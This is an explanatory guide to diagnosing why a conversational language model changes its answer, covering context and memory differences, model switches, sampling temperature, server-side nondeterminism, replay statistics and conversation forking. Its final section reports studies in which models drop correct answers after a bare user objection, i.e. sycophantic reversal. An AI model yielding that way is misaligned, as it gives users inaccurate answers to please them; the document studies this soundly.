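# Diagnosing why a language model suddenly changes its answer

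## What can differ between two answers, and what to record

A conversational language model is a program that writes text in reply to text. Most people use one through a chat product such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. Software developers can also send requests to a model through an API, an interface that lets one program call another. In either setting, the model can answer a question and then answer it differently a message or a week later. For example, a user might ask whether two medicines are safe to take together, and the model answers yes. The user then writes "I think that's wrong", and the model answers no.

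Finding out what caused the change does not establish which answer has better support. The user's doubt may have pushed the model away from a correct answer or away from a mistake, and chance may have produced either answer. An investigator needs records of what the model received, and usually repeated runs, to find the cause. Whether the medicines are safe together is a question for a pharmacist or a reliable reference, even if the answer never changed. If the change came from new material, such as a drug label that the product looked up between the two answers, the cause can also help show which answer has better support, but somebody still has to check that the label is current and concerns the right medicine.

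A turn is one message and its reply. A session is one conversation, which starts without the text of earlier conversations unless the product supplies some of it. Much of a diagnosis depends on whether the answer changed between two turns or between two sessions, because different things can vary in each case.

### How a reply comes about

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run, describes how a model writes its reply one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or punctuation mark. The model scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate to come next, based on the text so far. Software called the decoder picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. The final answer depends on the model's weights, the text it receives, how much reasoning it writes before answering, the decoder's choices and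 the servers that do the arithmetic.

The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it turns text into scores. Conversations do not change them, so a user's correction affects only sessions whose text includes it. The service can, however, switch to a different set of weights. A snapshot is a fixed version of a model that a developer can request by name. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, a name such as claude-sonnet-4-6 always refers to the same snapshot, while the older short name claude-sonnet-4-5 points to the most recent dated snapshot of that version. OpenAI's "chat-latest" is meant to change snapshots over time. OpenAI's *Changelog* shows that the company pointed it to a new one on June 24, 2026 and again on August 6, so a log that records only "chat-latest" does not show which snapshot produced an answer.

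In a chat product, the weights can change in the middle of a session. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* give several examples. In March 2026 the company made a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, the fallback for paying users who reach their usage limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking. That month it also retired the GPT-5.1 models and moved existing conversations to newer ones, so users who reopened an old chat got the next reply from a different model. In October 2025 it described a router that sends conversations with signs of acute distress to a model other than the one the user selected. The default model can also change between sessions. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the company began giving subscribers on several paid plans GPT-6 Sol on October 7, 2026, and planned to give Free and Go users GPT-6 Luna from the following day. A record of the model's name, its snapshot if there is one, the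 time and the user's plan would show any of these changes.

The context is all the text the model receives when it writes a reply. It includes the system prompt (instructions that the developer places before the conversation, usually hidden from the user), the conversation so far, and whatever the product adds from memory, documents or tools. OpenAI's developer guide *Conversation state* describes each request as "independent and stateless". The model keeps nothing from one turn to the next, so the application has to send the earlier messages again each time or have the server do it. The second answer in a session never has the same context as the first, because its context also includes at least the first answer and the user's new message.

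Text can also drop out between turns. Every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens for one request, so products cut or condense the older parts of long conversations. Developers can also lose text by accident. OpenAI warns in *Text generation* that the "instructions" field applies only to the current request. If a developer continues a conversation by pointing to the previous response and doesn't send the instructions again, the model doesn't receive them. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* for November 2026 describe a similar loss. When a conversation moves from Claude Fable 5.2 to most other models, the API removes the reasoning that Fable 5.2 produced, and the request succeeds without an error. In both cases the conversation looks complete on the user's screen even though text is missing from the context. A transcript is therefore better evidence of what the user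 and the model wrote than of what the model received.

The system prompt mostly varies between sessions. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company's apps start every conversation with a system prompt, which the company revises from time to time. These revisions do not apply to the API, so a developer who repeats a user's question through the API does not reproduce the conditions the user had. An earlier edition of *System prompts* gave the current date as an example of what the prompt supplies. If a prompt contains the date, two sessions on different days start from different contexts even when the user types the same words. Some revisions are meant to change behaviour directly. In January 2026, OpenAI updated the system prompt to make the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational.

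Memory is information about a user or earlier sessions that a product stores and inserts into later contexts. Retrieval fetches passages from documents, the web or a memory store. Both can differ between sessions and between turns. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT does not search a user's history for every response, so a remembered detail may be in the context for one answer and missing for the next. Remembered details can also shape the wording of a web search, so two users who ask for the same thing may get different pages. Pages also change over time. The useful record is a copy of the memory entries and retrieved passages, with the time. A link is a poor substitute because it leads to the current version of the page.

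Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and a setting controls how much. Both the user and the company can change it between turns, so a record of the setting should include the date. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened the thinking time of two settings for GPT-5.2 Thinking in ChatGPT. It also shortened a third, "Extended", by mistake, and restored it on February 4. Between those dates, users who had chosen "Extended" got less reasoning under the same label. Developers who rely on defaults can have the same problem. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it said the default reasoning effort was "medium". A developer who leaves the field empty should record the value that the service filled in.

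The decoder then chooses each token at random, according to probabilities it computes from the model's scores. It divides each score by a number called the temperature, raises *e* to the result, and divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to one. In an example from Hydari and Iqbal, four candidate tokens have the scores 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019, so the decoder picks something other than the most likely token more than a third of the time. A temperature of 0.5 raises the most likely token's probability to 0.869, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 0.453. Each token depends on the ones before it, so a different token early on can change a whole reply from yes to no. The decoder makes new random draws at every turn and in every session, and ordinary transcripts don't record them. A developer can record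 the temperature and, where the service offers one, the seed that starts the random sequence. Some models no longer let developers control the temperature. Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic released in October 2026, can reject requests that set one.

Servers add a small variation of their own, so the same prompt can get different replies even at a temperature of zero, where the decoder always takes the highest-scoring token. A server usually processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different score. If two tokens are nearly tied, that is enough to swap them, as Hydari and Iqbal explain. Other traffic on the machine can therefore change the reply even when the user's text stays the same.

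Companies also change the software around the weights. OpenAI reported on February 3, 2026 that GPT-5.2 ran about 40 per cent faster on its API with the weights unchanged, and on March 13 it fixed a fault in how GPT-5.4 read images but kept the model's name. Anthropic lists the request router, the safety classifiers (programs that screen messages for dangerous content) and the sampling logic as parts that can change under a fixed model name, with minor effects on behaviour. It says such an update is the most likely cause when a previously stable model starts to behave unexpectedly. That advice is reasonable for a developer who has already ruled out chance and a changed context, but premature for someone who has only two conflicting answers. An outsider can record only the time of each answer, the version of the app, and the company's dated release notes.

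### The possible causes, and what timing suggests

These layers yield five broad causes. They can act together, and a single conversation may contain several of them.

| Possible cause | What differs between the answers | Timing that points to it | What to look at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance variation | Random token choices; rounding on the servers | None in particular | Repeated runs of the same context; sampling settings |
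| The user's last message | The newest text in the context | Right after an objection or a hint | Exact wording of the message |
| Something else in the conversation | Earlier turns, or turns that dropped out | Late in a long session | Full transcript; context as sent |
| Stored memory or retrieved text | Passages that the product adds | A new session, or a search between the answers | Memory entries; retrieved passages |
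| A change to the model or the service | Weights, system prompt, reasoning setting or server software | Many users from one date | Model name, snapshot, settings, time, release notes |

Timing is the easiest evidence to collect, and it narrows the possible causes before anyone runs a test. If the answer changed in the turn after an objection, the objection is the obvious explanation, but timing alone can't confirm it, because the second reply was also a new random draw and might have differed even if the user had written "thanks, could you repeat that?"

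A change late in a long conversation suggests that the cause is the accumulated text or the loss of some of it. But the model may also have changed, because long conversations use up allowances and a user who reaches a limit may get the next reply from a fallback model. Without model names in the transcript, an investigator would blame the length of the conversation for a change caused by the switch of model.

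When the answer changes in a new session, earlier messages, such as an objection the user made last week, can have contributed only if the product's memory carried them over. The other possible causes are retrieval, the system prompt, the model, the settings, chance and the wording of the question, since people rarely type the same sentence twice.

If many users report the same change from one date, the cause is unlikely to be any individual's conversation or memory, and the next things to check are the service and any source that all of them retrieve. The date may vary between users, however, because companies release models in stages. In October 2026, according to OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Terra was rolling out across several plans of ChatGPT's Work and Codex products, and some subscribers would see a different default model from others. Two people comparing answers on the same afternoon may be using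 different systems, so each report needs the plan, region and app version as well as the date. One person's report that an answer changed "after the update" is weak evidence, because there is nearly always a recent update.

### What users, developers and providers can see

An ordinary chat user sees the conversation, the model name in the menu, the reasoning setting and some of what the product remembers, but this information is incomplete. ChatGPT's memory summary leaves things out, and OpenAI acknowledges that the list of memory sources under a reply may not show everything that shaped it. Those sources also disappear when the user shares the conversation by link, so the shared version omits some of what the user could see. For Claude, Anthropic publishes only one version of the core system prompt for current models, which applies to some chats with web search turned off. A user with web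 search on therefore cannot look up the instructions the model received.

A user can remove some of the unknowns by choosing the "unpersonalized" option for a temporary chat in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, this option leaves out memory, custom instructions and plugins, and the user must choose it before the first message. OpenAI may still use limited information from earlier conversations for safety purposes. Temporary chats don't appear in the user's history unless saved, so a user who wants a record of the check needs to save the chat or copy the text before closing it.

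A developer with API access can record much more. Developers write the system prompt, assemble the messages, choose the snapshot and run many of the tools, so they can log nearly the whole context exactly as sent. OpenAI says it keeps each response for 30 days by default, and developers can look it up unless they have switched storage off. In October 2026 Anthropic introduced a beta feature that exports traces of API requests to the developer's own monitoring system. Developers cannot see the batch, the router or the classifiers, and often they cannot see the model's full reasoning either. With Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, the API leaves out the reasoning text unless the developer asks for a summary.

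According to Anthropic, organisations on its enterprise plan can retrieve their members' chats and, since October 2026, each member's saved standing instructions. An investigator inside a company may therefore be able to get material that the user forgot to keep.

The provider, the company that runs the model, controls everything else: the unpublished system prompts, the routing decisions, and the exact software on the servers. But it can reconstruct an answer only if its systems logged the relevant facts and still have them. For systems that use tools, Hydari and Iqbal recommend logging the constructed context, the model's output, each tool call and its result, and any retries or interventions by safety filters because, they argue, the final answer often doesn't show where the variation entered. The same advice applies to a developer who builds a product on someone else's model, since the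 developer is the provider to that product's users.

### The record to keep

For each of the two answers, the record should contain as much of the following as the investigator can get:

- the full transcript, with every message in its exact wording and order, including messages the user edited or replies the user regenerated;
- the system prompt and any custom instructions;
- the memory entries in force, and the passages or tool results that entered the context;
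- the model's name and snapshot, as the service reported them for that reply;
- the reasoning setting, the temperature and any other settings, with a note of which ones were left at their defaults;
- the date and time with the time zone, the product and its version, and the user's plan and region.

An entry that nobody can recover should be marked "unknown". If the system prompt is unknown for both answers, a change in it could still be the cause, and readers tend to overlook that when the entry is blank.

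It is best to make the record before asking the model anything more. In an ordinary chat with memory switched on, the product may bring material from a conversation about the discrepancy into later sessions, which would change the context being investigated. Waiting also risks losing the stored response or access to the model. OpenAI stores responses for 30 days by default, and providers retire model snapshots. Anthropic, for example, has scheduled the retirement of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from its API for November 30, 2026. After that, a developer with a complete log will still have the context but can no longer send it to the same model through that service.

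## Repeating the question to separate stable from unstable answers

When a model gives conflicting answers in two contexts, one reply from each is weak evidence, because chance may have produced either. To find out how often the model gives each answer, an investigator can replay each context, sending the recorded text to the model many times without changing it. An answer is stable if it appears in nearly all replays of the same context, and unstable if it alternates with others.

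In the medicines example, the old context ends with the user asking whether the two medicines are safe together. The new context also contains the model's "yes" and the user's reply, "I think that's wrong". The investigator replays each context perhaps twenty times, sorts the replies by meaning and compares the counts.

| Replays of the old context | Replays of the new context | Likely explanation of the original change from yes to no |
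|---|---|---|
| Nearly all yes | Nearly all no | Something in the new context changes the answer |
| Mixed | Mixed in similar proportions | Chance is enough |
| Nearly all no | Nearly all no | The original "yes" was an unusual draw |
| Nearly all yes | Nearly all yes | The original "no" was an unusual draw |

The last two rows have another possible explanation. If one of the original answers never comes back, the replays may not reproduce the original conditions, because a memory entry is missing from the record or the model has changed since. The investigator should check the record before attributing the result to chance.

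Each replay has to be a separate request, since asking again in the same conversation puts the earlier answers into the context. Alternating between the old and new contexts helps, so that any change on the servers during the test affects both. The settings should match the original ones, except that the seed should not be fixed. A fixed seed makes the decoder repeat the same random choices and can make an unstable answer look stable. Although *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) recommends fixed seeds, it does so for research that others will want to reproduce. It also recommends archiving raw outputs, which is just as useful here because someone can sort the replies again later.

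Caching can have the same effect. If a service stores a reply and returns it twenty times, the investigator has only one observation. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues avoided commercial services in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025), partly because those services may use undisclosed caches.

A user without API access can open a new temporary chat for each repeat. This works if the question was the first message of the conversation. It works badly for later questions because the model will reply differently to the earlier messages, so the context will no longer match.

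### Temperature and sampling

If token *i* has the score zᵢ and the temperature is T, the decoder gives it the probability

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities is exp((z₁ − z₂) / T), so it depends only on the gap between their scores and on the temperature. In Hydari and Iqbal's four-token example, the top two scores are 2.5 and 1.35. At a temperature of 1 the first token is about 3.2 times as likely as the second. At 0.5 it is 10 times as likely, and at 2 only 1.8 times. At a temperature of zero the formula would divide by zero, so software skips it and uses greedy decoding, which always takes the highest-scoring token.

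Many decoders also discard unlikely tokens before the draw. In top-p sampling, the decoder keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*, then rescales those probabilities. With *p* set to 0.8 and a temperature of 1, only two tokens remain in the example, with probabilities of 0.76 and 0.24. The third token's chance falls from 14 per cent to zero. A replay with a different top-p setting can therefore make a minority answer disappear or reappear.

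Replaying a question at temperature zero can misidentify the answer a model gives most often. Suppose a model is asked whether a combination is safe, and its reply starts with "Yes" 40 per cent of the time, "No" 35 per cent and "Avoid" 25 per cent, with the rest of the reply following from the first word. Greedy decoding gives "Yes" every time, but sampling at a temperature of 1 produces a warning against the combination in 60 per cent of replies, because both "No" and "Avoid" lead to one.

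The developer may not be able to choose the temperature. In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a user quotes an error message rejecting a temperature of 0.2 because the model supports only the default of 1.

### Why answers vary at temperature zero

Greedy decoding doesn't sample randomly, but replies still vary because servers round after each addition and the order of the additions can change. For example, with three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

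A model computes its scores from very long sums like this. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, explains why the order of addition changes. When a server processes a large batch of requests, each processor core can add up one request's numbers from start to finish. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software splits a single sum among several cores and then adds the partial results. The same request can therefore be rounded differently on a busy server than on a quiet one.

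Other researchers, including Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, had attributed the reordering to how the hardware schedules parallel work. Thinking Machines Lab argues that scheduling is not the cause when a language model writes a reply. On a graphics processor, repeating the same multiplication 1,000 times gives exactly the same result each time, but multiplying one row of numbers alone gives a different result from multiplying it as part of a large batch.

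To measure the effect, the company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, at temperature zero. It got 80 distinct replies, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The company then replaced the operations responsible with versions that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 replies came out the same. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the fix increased the running time from 26 seconds to 55, or 42 after some tuning. Developers who run their own models can use the fix, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how a second serving system adopted it.

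Queens is part of New York City, so the replies did not disagree on a fact where they first split in that test. The company counted the distinct texts but not how many of those 80 disagreed about anything. The test is therefore good evidence that replies vary at temperature zero, but weak evidence about how often the answers in them change.

Yuan and colleagues give an example of two nearly tied tokens whose ranking switched between runs of the same question. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" had 43.91 per cent. In the other, "have" was ahead, with 46.65 per cent to 46.64 per cent for "know".

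Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured these shifts by running each test question 50 times alongside other requests. They used open models of up to 12 billion parameters on four kinds of processor. Tokens with probabilities between roughly 0.1 and 0.9 varied most from run to run, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. The underlying scores varied by similar amounts throughout, and the difference comes from the formula that converts scores into probabilities. With two candidate tokens, a small shift δ in the gap between their scores changes a token's probability p by about p(1 − p)δ. A shift of 0.1 takes a token from 50 per cent to 52.5, but from 99 per cent only to 99.1. Each run used a single processor, and the variation may be larger when a service spreads a model over several.

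Fu and colleagues suggest that the token probabilities from a single run might be enough to estimate how sensitive a reply is to rounding. This is worth trying where an API returns log probabilities, but it can mislead when the model reasons before it answers. Once the reasoning has concluded that two medicines interact, the token "No" is almost certain, even though a different token several hundred words earlier might have led to the opposite conclusion.

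Rounding is also more likely to change an answer when the model writes long reasoning. Yuan and colleagues tested four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. On a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of one small reasoning model had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the combinations, or nearly three problems. For a model of similar size that doesn't write long reasoning, it was 1.7 points. Both standard deviations fell to nearly zero with 32-bit numbers, which keep more digits than the usual 16-bit ones. The runs varied the hardware as well as the batch size, so they probably overstate the variation on a single server.

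In most replays, sampling causes much more variation than rounding. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that about 24 per cent of gpt-4o-mini's outputs were distinct when identical prompts were repeated at temperature zero. At temperature 0.7, almost every run produced a new text.

### Sorting the replies by meaning

Nearly every reply may be worded differently, so counting distinct wordings doesn't help with the diagnosis. The investigator has to group the replies by the answer they give, and it is best to define the groups before reading any replies. For the medicines, four groups might be enough: safe, unsafe, safe only under a stated condition, and no definite answer.

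Two replies have the same meaning if, given the question, each implies the other. "Yes, that's fine" and "They're safe together" meet this condition. "They're safe together" and "They're safe at low doses" don't, because the second doesn't cover high doses. That difference matters if it could change what the user does next, as it could for someone on a high dose but not for someone on a low one.

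Some tasks make it easy to tell whether answers differ in substance. In *Large Language Models for Fault Localization* (2025), researchers asked models to find the faulty lines in a program, sending each case 13 times at temperature zero. The sets of lines still differed between calls, and this difference is substantive because a programmer would look in different places.

Automatic matching saves time, but a program that looks for identical text counts every rewording as a new answer, and one that measures shared words can miss a reversal. Jaccard similarity, a common measure, divides the number of words two texts share by the number of different words in both. "It is safe to take them together" and "It is not safe to take them together" share seven of eight words, so they score 0.875. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* reports an average similarity of 0.89 among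 gpt-4o-mini's repeated outputs. Since this contradictory pair scores almost the same, a high average doesn't guarantee that the answers agree.

A keyword search that takes the first "yes" or "no" can also fail, because it would file "No problem, they're safe together" under "no". Pinhanez and colleagues avoided this by having the models begin with the letter of a multiple-choice option and, in most runs, cutting replies off after three tokens. This made the answers easy to match, but a model that must choose a letter immediately may answer differently from one that can explain itself.

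A second language model can sort replies by meaning and handles rewording better, but it can still miss a qualification, and its sorting can vary between runs. Someone should sort a sample by hand, without seeing which context each reply came from, and compare the results with the model's. Even a matching program that misplaces only 5 per cent of replies at random will produce, on average, one false exception in twenty replays of a perfectly stable answer. If that error rate applies in both contexts, the measured gap between them shrinks by a tenth.

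Unequal error rates are worse because they can create a gap where none exists. A reply to an objection may open with "You're right to question that" and then defend the original answer. If the program counts those replies as reversals, the new context will appear to change the answer when it has changed only the opening sentence.

### What the counts can establish

Suppose the model gives answer A with probability *p* and answer B otherwise, and each reply is independent. Two replies to the same context differ if A comes first and B second, or the reverse, so the probability that they differ is 2*p*(1 − *p*). This is 18 per cent even at *p* = 0.9, and 48 per cent at *p* = 0.6, close to the maximum of 50 per cent. A user who asks twice and gets two different answers has therefore learned very little about the cause.

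Twenty identical replies don't rule out a rival answer that the model gives about one time in seven. If the rival has probability *r*, twenty replays all miss it with probability (1 − r)²⁰, which equals 0.05 when r ≈ 0.14. That value is the upper limit on *r* at 95 per cent confidence (one-sided). The limit is 45 per cent after five identical replies and 3 per cent after 100.

For mixed counts, a Wilson interval gives a range of underlying rates that fit the result. If *k* of *n* replies give a particular answer and p̂ = k/n, the ends of the interval are

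[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. The simpler textbook formula, p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), works badly with small samples. For 18 out of 20 it gives an upper end above 100 per cent.

Suppose 18 of 20 replays of the old context give "yes", against 5 of 20 for the new one. The Wilson intervals, about 0.70 to 0.97 and 0.11 to 0.47, don't overlap, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference. We can't tell from these counts which part of the new context is responsible. It could be the user's objection or the model's first answer, since the new context contains both.

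With 14 and 10 out of 20, the intervals are about 0.48 to 0.85 and 0.30 to 0.70. They overlap heavily, but overlap doesn't prove that the contexts are alike. It is better to calculate an interval for the difference between the two rates. One common method builds it from the two Wilson intervals. If l₁ is the lower end of the first interval and u₂ the upper end of the second, the lower limit of the difference is

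(p̂₁ − p̂₂) − √((p̂₁ − l₁)² + (u₂ − p̂₂)²)

and the upper limit swaps the ends and adds the root. For 14 and 10, the difference runs from −0.10 to 0.45. The new context may have no effect, or it may lower the rate of "yes" by nearly half the replies, so this pair of counts settles nothing. With 16 and 9, the two Wilson intervals still overlap slightly, but the difference runs from 0.05 to 0.58 and excludes zero.

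The obvious remedy is to run many more replays. If the true rates are 70 and 50 per cent, an investigator needs a little over 90 replays of each context to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Choosing the number in advance is important because someone who keeps going until the counts look different will eventually find a difference even when the true rates are equal.

Pinhanez and colleagues used a simpler rule on a large scale. They asked each multiple-choice question ten times and called an answer consistent if the model chose the same option at least nine times. The small model Llama-3-8B was consistent on 53 per cent of the general-knowledge questions at a temperature of 0.3, and on 11 per cent at 1.0. Three larger models, with 50 to 80 billion parameters, ranged from 87 to 99 per cent. The rule is rather generous, because a model that chose one option 80 per cent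 of the time would still pass on 38 per cent of questions. The models are also older, so the figures are a poor guide to how a current one will behave on a particular question.

Llama-3-8B's overall score varied by only about half a percentage point between runs, although many of its individual answers changed. A steady benchmark score therefore doesn't mean that a model will answer the same question the same way twice.

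A stable answer can still be wrong. At a temperature of 0.3, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 consistently chose a wrong option on 18 per cent of the questions. If twenty replays all produce the answer that the medicines are safe, the investigator knows what the model tends to answer in that context but still has to find out whether the medicines are safe.

### Measuring the spread with semantic entropy

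Semantic entropy reduces a set of sorted replies to one number that measures how far they spread over different meanings. In its simplest form, the investigator takes the share of replies in each group, p₁, p₂ and so on, and calculates

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The result is 0 bits when every reply has the same meaning and 1 bit when the replies split evenly between two answers. A split of 18 to 2 gives 0.47 bits, and 12 to 8 gives 0.97. If all twenty replies were worded differently, the same calculation on the raw texts would give 4.3 bits regardless of what they meant.

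Entropy is useful for scanning many questions to find the ones with unstable answers. It is unsuitable for comparing two contexts because it ignores which answer is more common. Eighteen "yes" and two "no" answers give the same entropy, 0.47 bits, as two "yes" and eighteen "no", so the report also needs the counts for each answer.

Sorting errors also affect semantic entropy. If a program wrongly splits the eighteen matching replies into two groups of nine, the entropy rises from 0.47 to 1.37 bits. A small sample can instead make the entropy too low. Twenty identical replies give an entropy of zero, although a different answer may still have a probability of 14 per cent.

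### Rewording the question

Replaying a question tests only one wording. An answer can be stable for that wording but different for another, which matters when the user worded the question differently in two sessions. To test this, an investigator writes several paraphrases, asks somebody else to confirm that they mean the same thing, and replays each one as often as the original.

The paraphrases should not change the facts or the user's apparent opinion. "I've read that these are safe together, is that right?" hints at an answer, so if the model answers differently, the hint may be the cause. Some paraphrases also reverse the meaning of "yes". "Is it dangerous to combine these?" is a fair rewording of "Are these safe together?", but "yes" to one matches "no" to the other, so the investigator has to record what each reply claims about the medicines.

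Repeating a prompt exactly shows how much a model's output varies when the wording stays the same. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models*, 24 per cent of gpt-4o-mini's outputs were distinct under exact repeats at temperature zero, compared with 57 per cent when the prompts were altered. For llama3.1-8b, the share rose from 9 to 27 per cent. Wording clearly affected the text beyond ordinary run-to-run variation, but the study didn't measure meaning, so some distinct outputs may have given the same answer.

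A comparison of paraphrases is hard to interpret without knowing how much replies to the same prompt vary. *LLMbench* (2026) describes a tool that makes small changes to a prompt and measures how many words the new reply shares with the original one. In one example, the overlap was only 33 per cent when a full stop was added to the prompt, and 35 per cent when "please" was added. The full stop may have had no effect, because two replies to an unchanged prompt can differ just as much.

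Investigators should keep the results for each wording separate. Suppose an investigator replays five wordings twenty times each, and four always produce "yes" while the fifth always produces "no". The answer never varied within a wording, but the pooled result of 80 "yes" out of 100, with a Wilson interval of 0.71 to 0.87, looks like chance variation. The investigator should look for what is different about the fifth wording. They should also be careful about predicting the answer to a sixth, because the test covered only five wordings, however many times each one ran.

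## Testing whether the user's last message caused the change

In the medicines example, the investigator can fork the conversation to test whether the user's "I think that's wrong" led to the model's later "no". Forking means copying the conversation up to a chosen turn and continuing it with a different message. The investigator keeps everything through the model's "yes", replaces the objection with other messages, and compares how often each one leads to "no". Replays alone cannot show whether the objection or the model's own "yes" led to the change.

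### Making the forks

Five messages cover most of the possibilities:

- a plain re-ask: "Are these two medicines safe together?";
- agreement: "Yes, that's right", then the same question;
- an empty challenge: "I think that's wrong", then the same question;
- a bare rival answer: "They aren't safe together", then the same question;
- a rival answer with reasons: "They aren't safe together, because both of them thin the blood", then the same question.

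The investigator sends each fork perhaps twenty times, in alternating order and with the original settings. The re-ask is the control, since it shows how often the answer changes merely because the model answers a second time. Huang and Zhang (2026) used a similar control in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*. They deleted the user's line but kept everything else, including the request for a new answer, then subtracted the rate of changed answers without the line from the rate with it. If the service returned a record of the model's reasoning with the first answer, each fork should include it, as Huang and Zhang's did for GPT-6 Astra.

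In the original conversation, the user objected without repeating the question. The empty challenge should therefore lead to "no" about as often as replays of the original message did. If it doesn't, the added question itself affects the answer.

Yes-or-no questions cause two further difficulties. First, an objection to "yes" implies "no", so the empty challenge comes close to naming a rival answer. With a question like "What is the maximum daily dose?", an objection leaves the alternative open. Second, Huang and Zhang found that pressure shifted replies towards the word "no" in yes-or-no formats. To check for this, investigators can end half of the forks with the reversed question, "Is it dangerous to combine these?"

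A user without API access can fork the conversation by editing an earlier message, if the product allows it. Memory should be off, because a stored note of the user's opinion would reach every fork.

### Reading the results

| Replies that switch to "no" | What the pattern suggests |
|---|---|
| Few after any message, including the original one | The original "no" was an unusual draw, or the record is incomplete |
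| Many after every message, including agreement | The objection wasn't needed; the first "yes" may have been an unusual draw, or earlier text favours "no" |
| Many after a re-ask, few after agreement | A repeated question is enough and may act as a sign of doubt |
| Few after a re-ask or agreement, many after an empty challenge | Doubt alone is enough |
| Few after an empty challenge, many after a bare rival answer | The named answer makes the difference |
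| Few after a bare rival answer, many after the same answer with reasons | The reasons, or the extra length and detail, make the difference |

Suppose the model answers "no" in 1 of 20 replies to the re-ask and 15 of 20 replies to the empty challenge. The interval for the difference, calculated as for the earlier replays, runs from 0.41 to 0.84, which is good evidence that the objection matters in this conversation. But comparing four messages against the same re-ask raises the chance of at least one false alarm from 5 per cent to nearly 20, so the investigator should name the main comparison in advance. This is normally the re-ask against the message closest to what the user wrote.

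The test measures the effect of the last message given the conversation before it. A third objection may change the answer only because the user has already objected twice, and forking the conversation just before the third objection keeps the first two in every branch.

### Which kinds of message change answers

Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, compared nearly the same set of messages on open models. Tran kept a short-answer question and the model's first answer fixed and varied the user's second message, to separate the effect of what the user does (asking again, agreeing or objecting) from that of the payload, the specific answer the message puts forward. The most detailed results are for the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B on 200 trivia questions from TriviaQA. The model initially got 119 right and 81 wrong.

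| Second message | Right answers turned wrong | Wrong answers repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Re-ask | 5 | 0 |
| Shorter re-ask ("Again, briefly") | 12 | 4 |
| Agreement | 8 | 2 |
| Empty challenge ("I think that's wrong") | 71 | 12 |
| Wrong answer, stated alone | 77 | 1 |
| Wrong answer with an objection | 30 | 0 |
| Correct answer, stated alone | 10 | 57 |
| Correct answer with an objection | 15 | 65 |

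The empty challenge changed 60 per cent of the right answers and corrected 15 per cent of the wrong ones. Tran attributes this to added randomness. That is plausible because a trivia question has one right answer and many wrong ones, so a model that switches at random will nearly always switch to a wrong one.

Tran concludes that the answer proposed in the user's message causes the change and that the rest of the message has almost no effect. The table supports this for corrected mistakes, since proposing the correct answer fixed 57 mistakes without an objection and 65 with one. It doesn't support this for right answers that became wrong, because an objection that named no alternative, such as "I think that's wrong", caused almost as many of these changes as proposing a wrong answer did. Someone investigating a changed answer should therefore treat such an objection as a serious candidate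 for the cause.

The first re-ask told the model not to change its answer unless it was sure it had been wrong, so the shorter re-ask is a fairer control. Some right answers were counted as lost after the user supplied the correct answer, but most of these were errors by the matching program. Surprisingly, the model lost fewer right answers when the user's wrong answer came with an objection. The objection may not be the reason, because the two messages also differed in other wording.

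The pattern for repairs held across Tran's main set of models, which had 3 to 14 billion parameters. Tran used a 32-billion-parameter model only in follow-up tests on errors that had survived a re-ask. In Tran's tabulated results for six other models and two other question sets, an objection that gave the correct answer repaired between 48 and 116 of 200 answers, while re-asking repaired at most 11. The number of right answers lost varied more. On TriviaQA, an objection that gave a wrong answer overturned 8 right answers from Phi-4 and 56 from Llama-3-8B. Tran also tried 27 everyday paraphrases on the first set of conversations. Those that named no answer repaired 2.6 per cent on average, and those that named the correct one repaired 27.5 per cent.

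Tran's study is a single-author preprint on short English answers from open models. Most of it is exploratory. Neither of the two hypotheses Tran registered before the pilot met its target, and Tran arrived at the comparison of messages after looking at the data. Tran took one reply per question with greedy decoding, so the counts show how many answers changed, but not the probability that a particular conversation would change if someone replayed it.

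Results from one small model don't reliably predict results from another. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports that pushback without content produced sycophantic answers 38.6 per cent of the time in Llama-3.1-8B, 10.7 per cent in Mistral-7B and 0.8 per cent in Gemma-2-9B.

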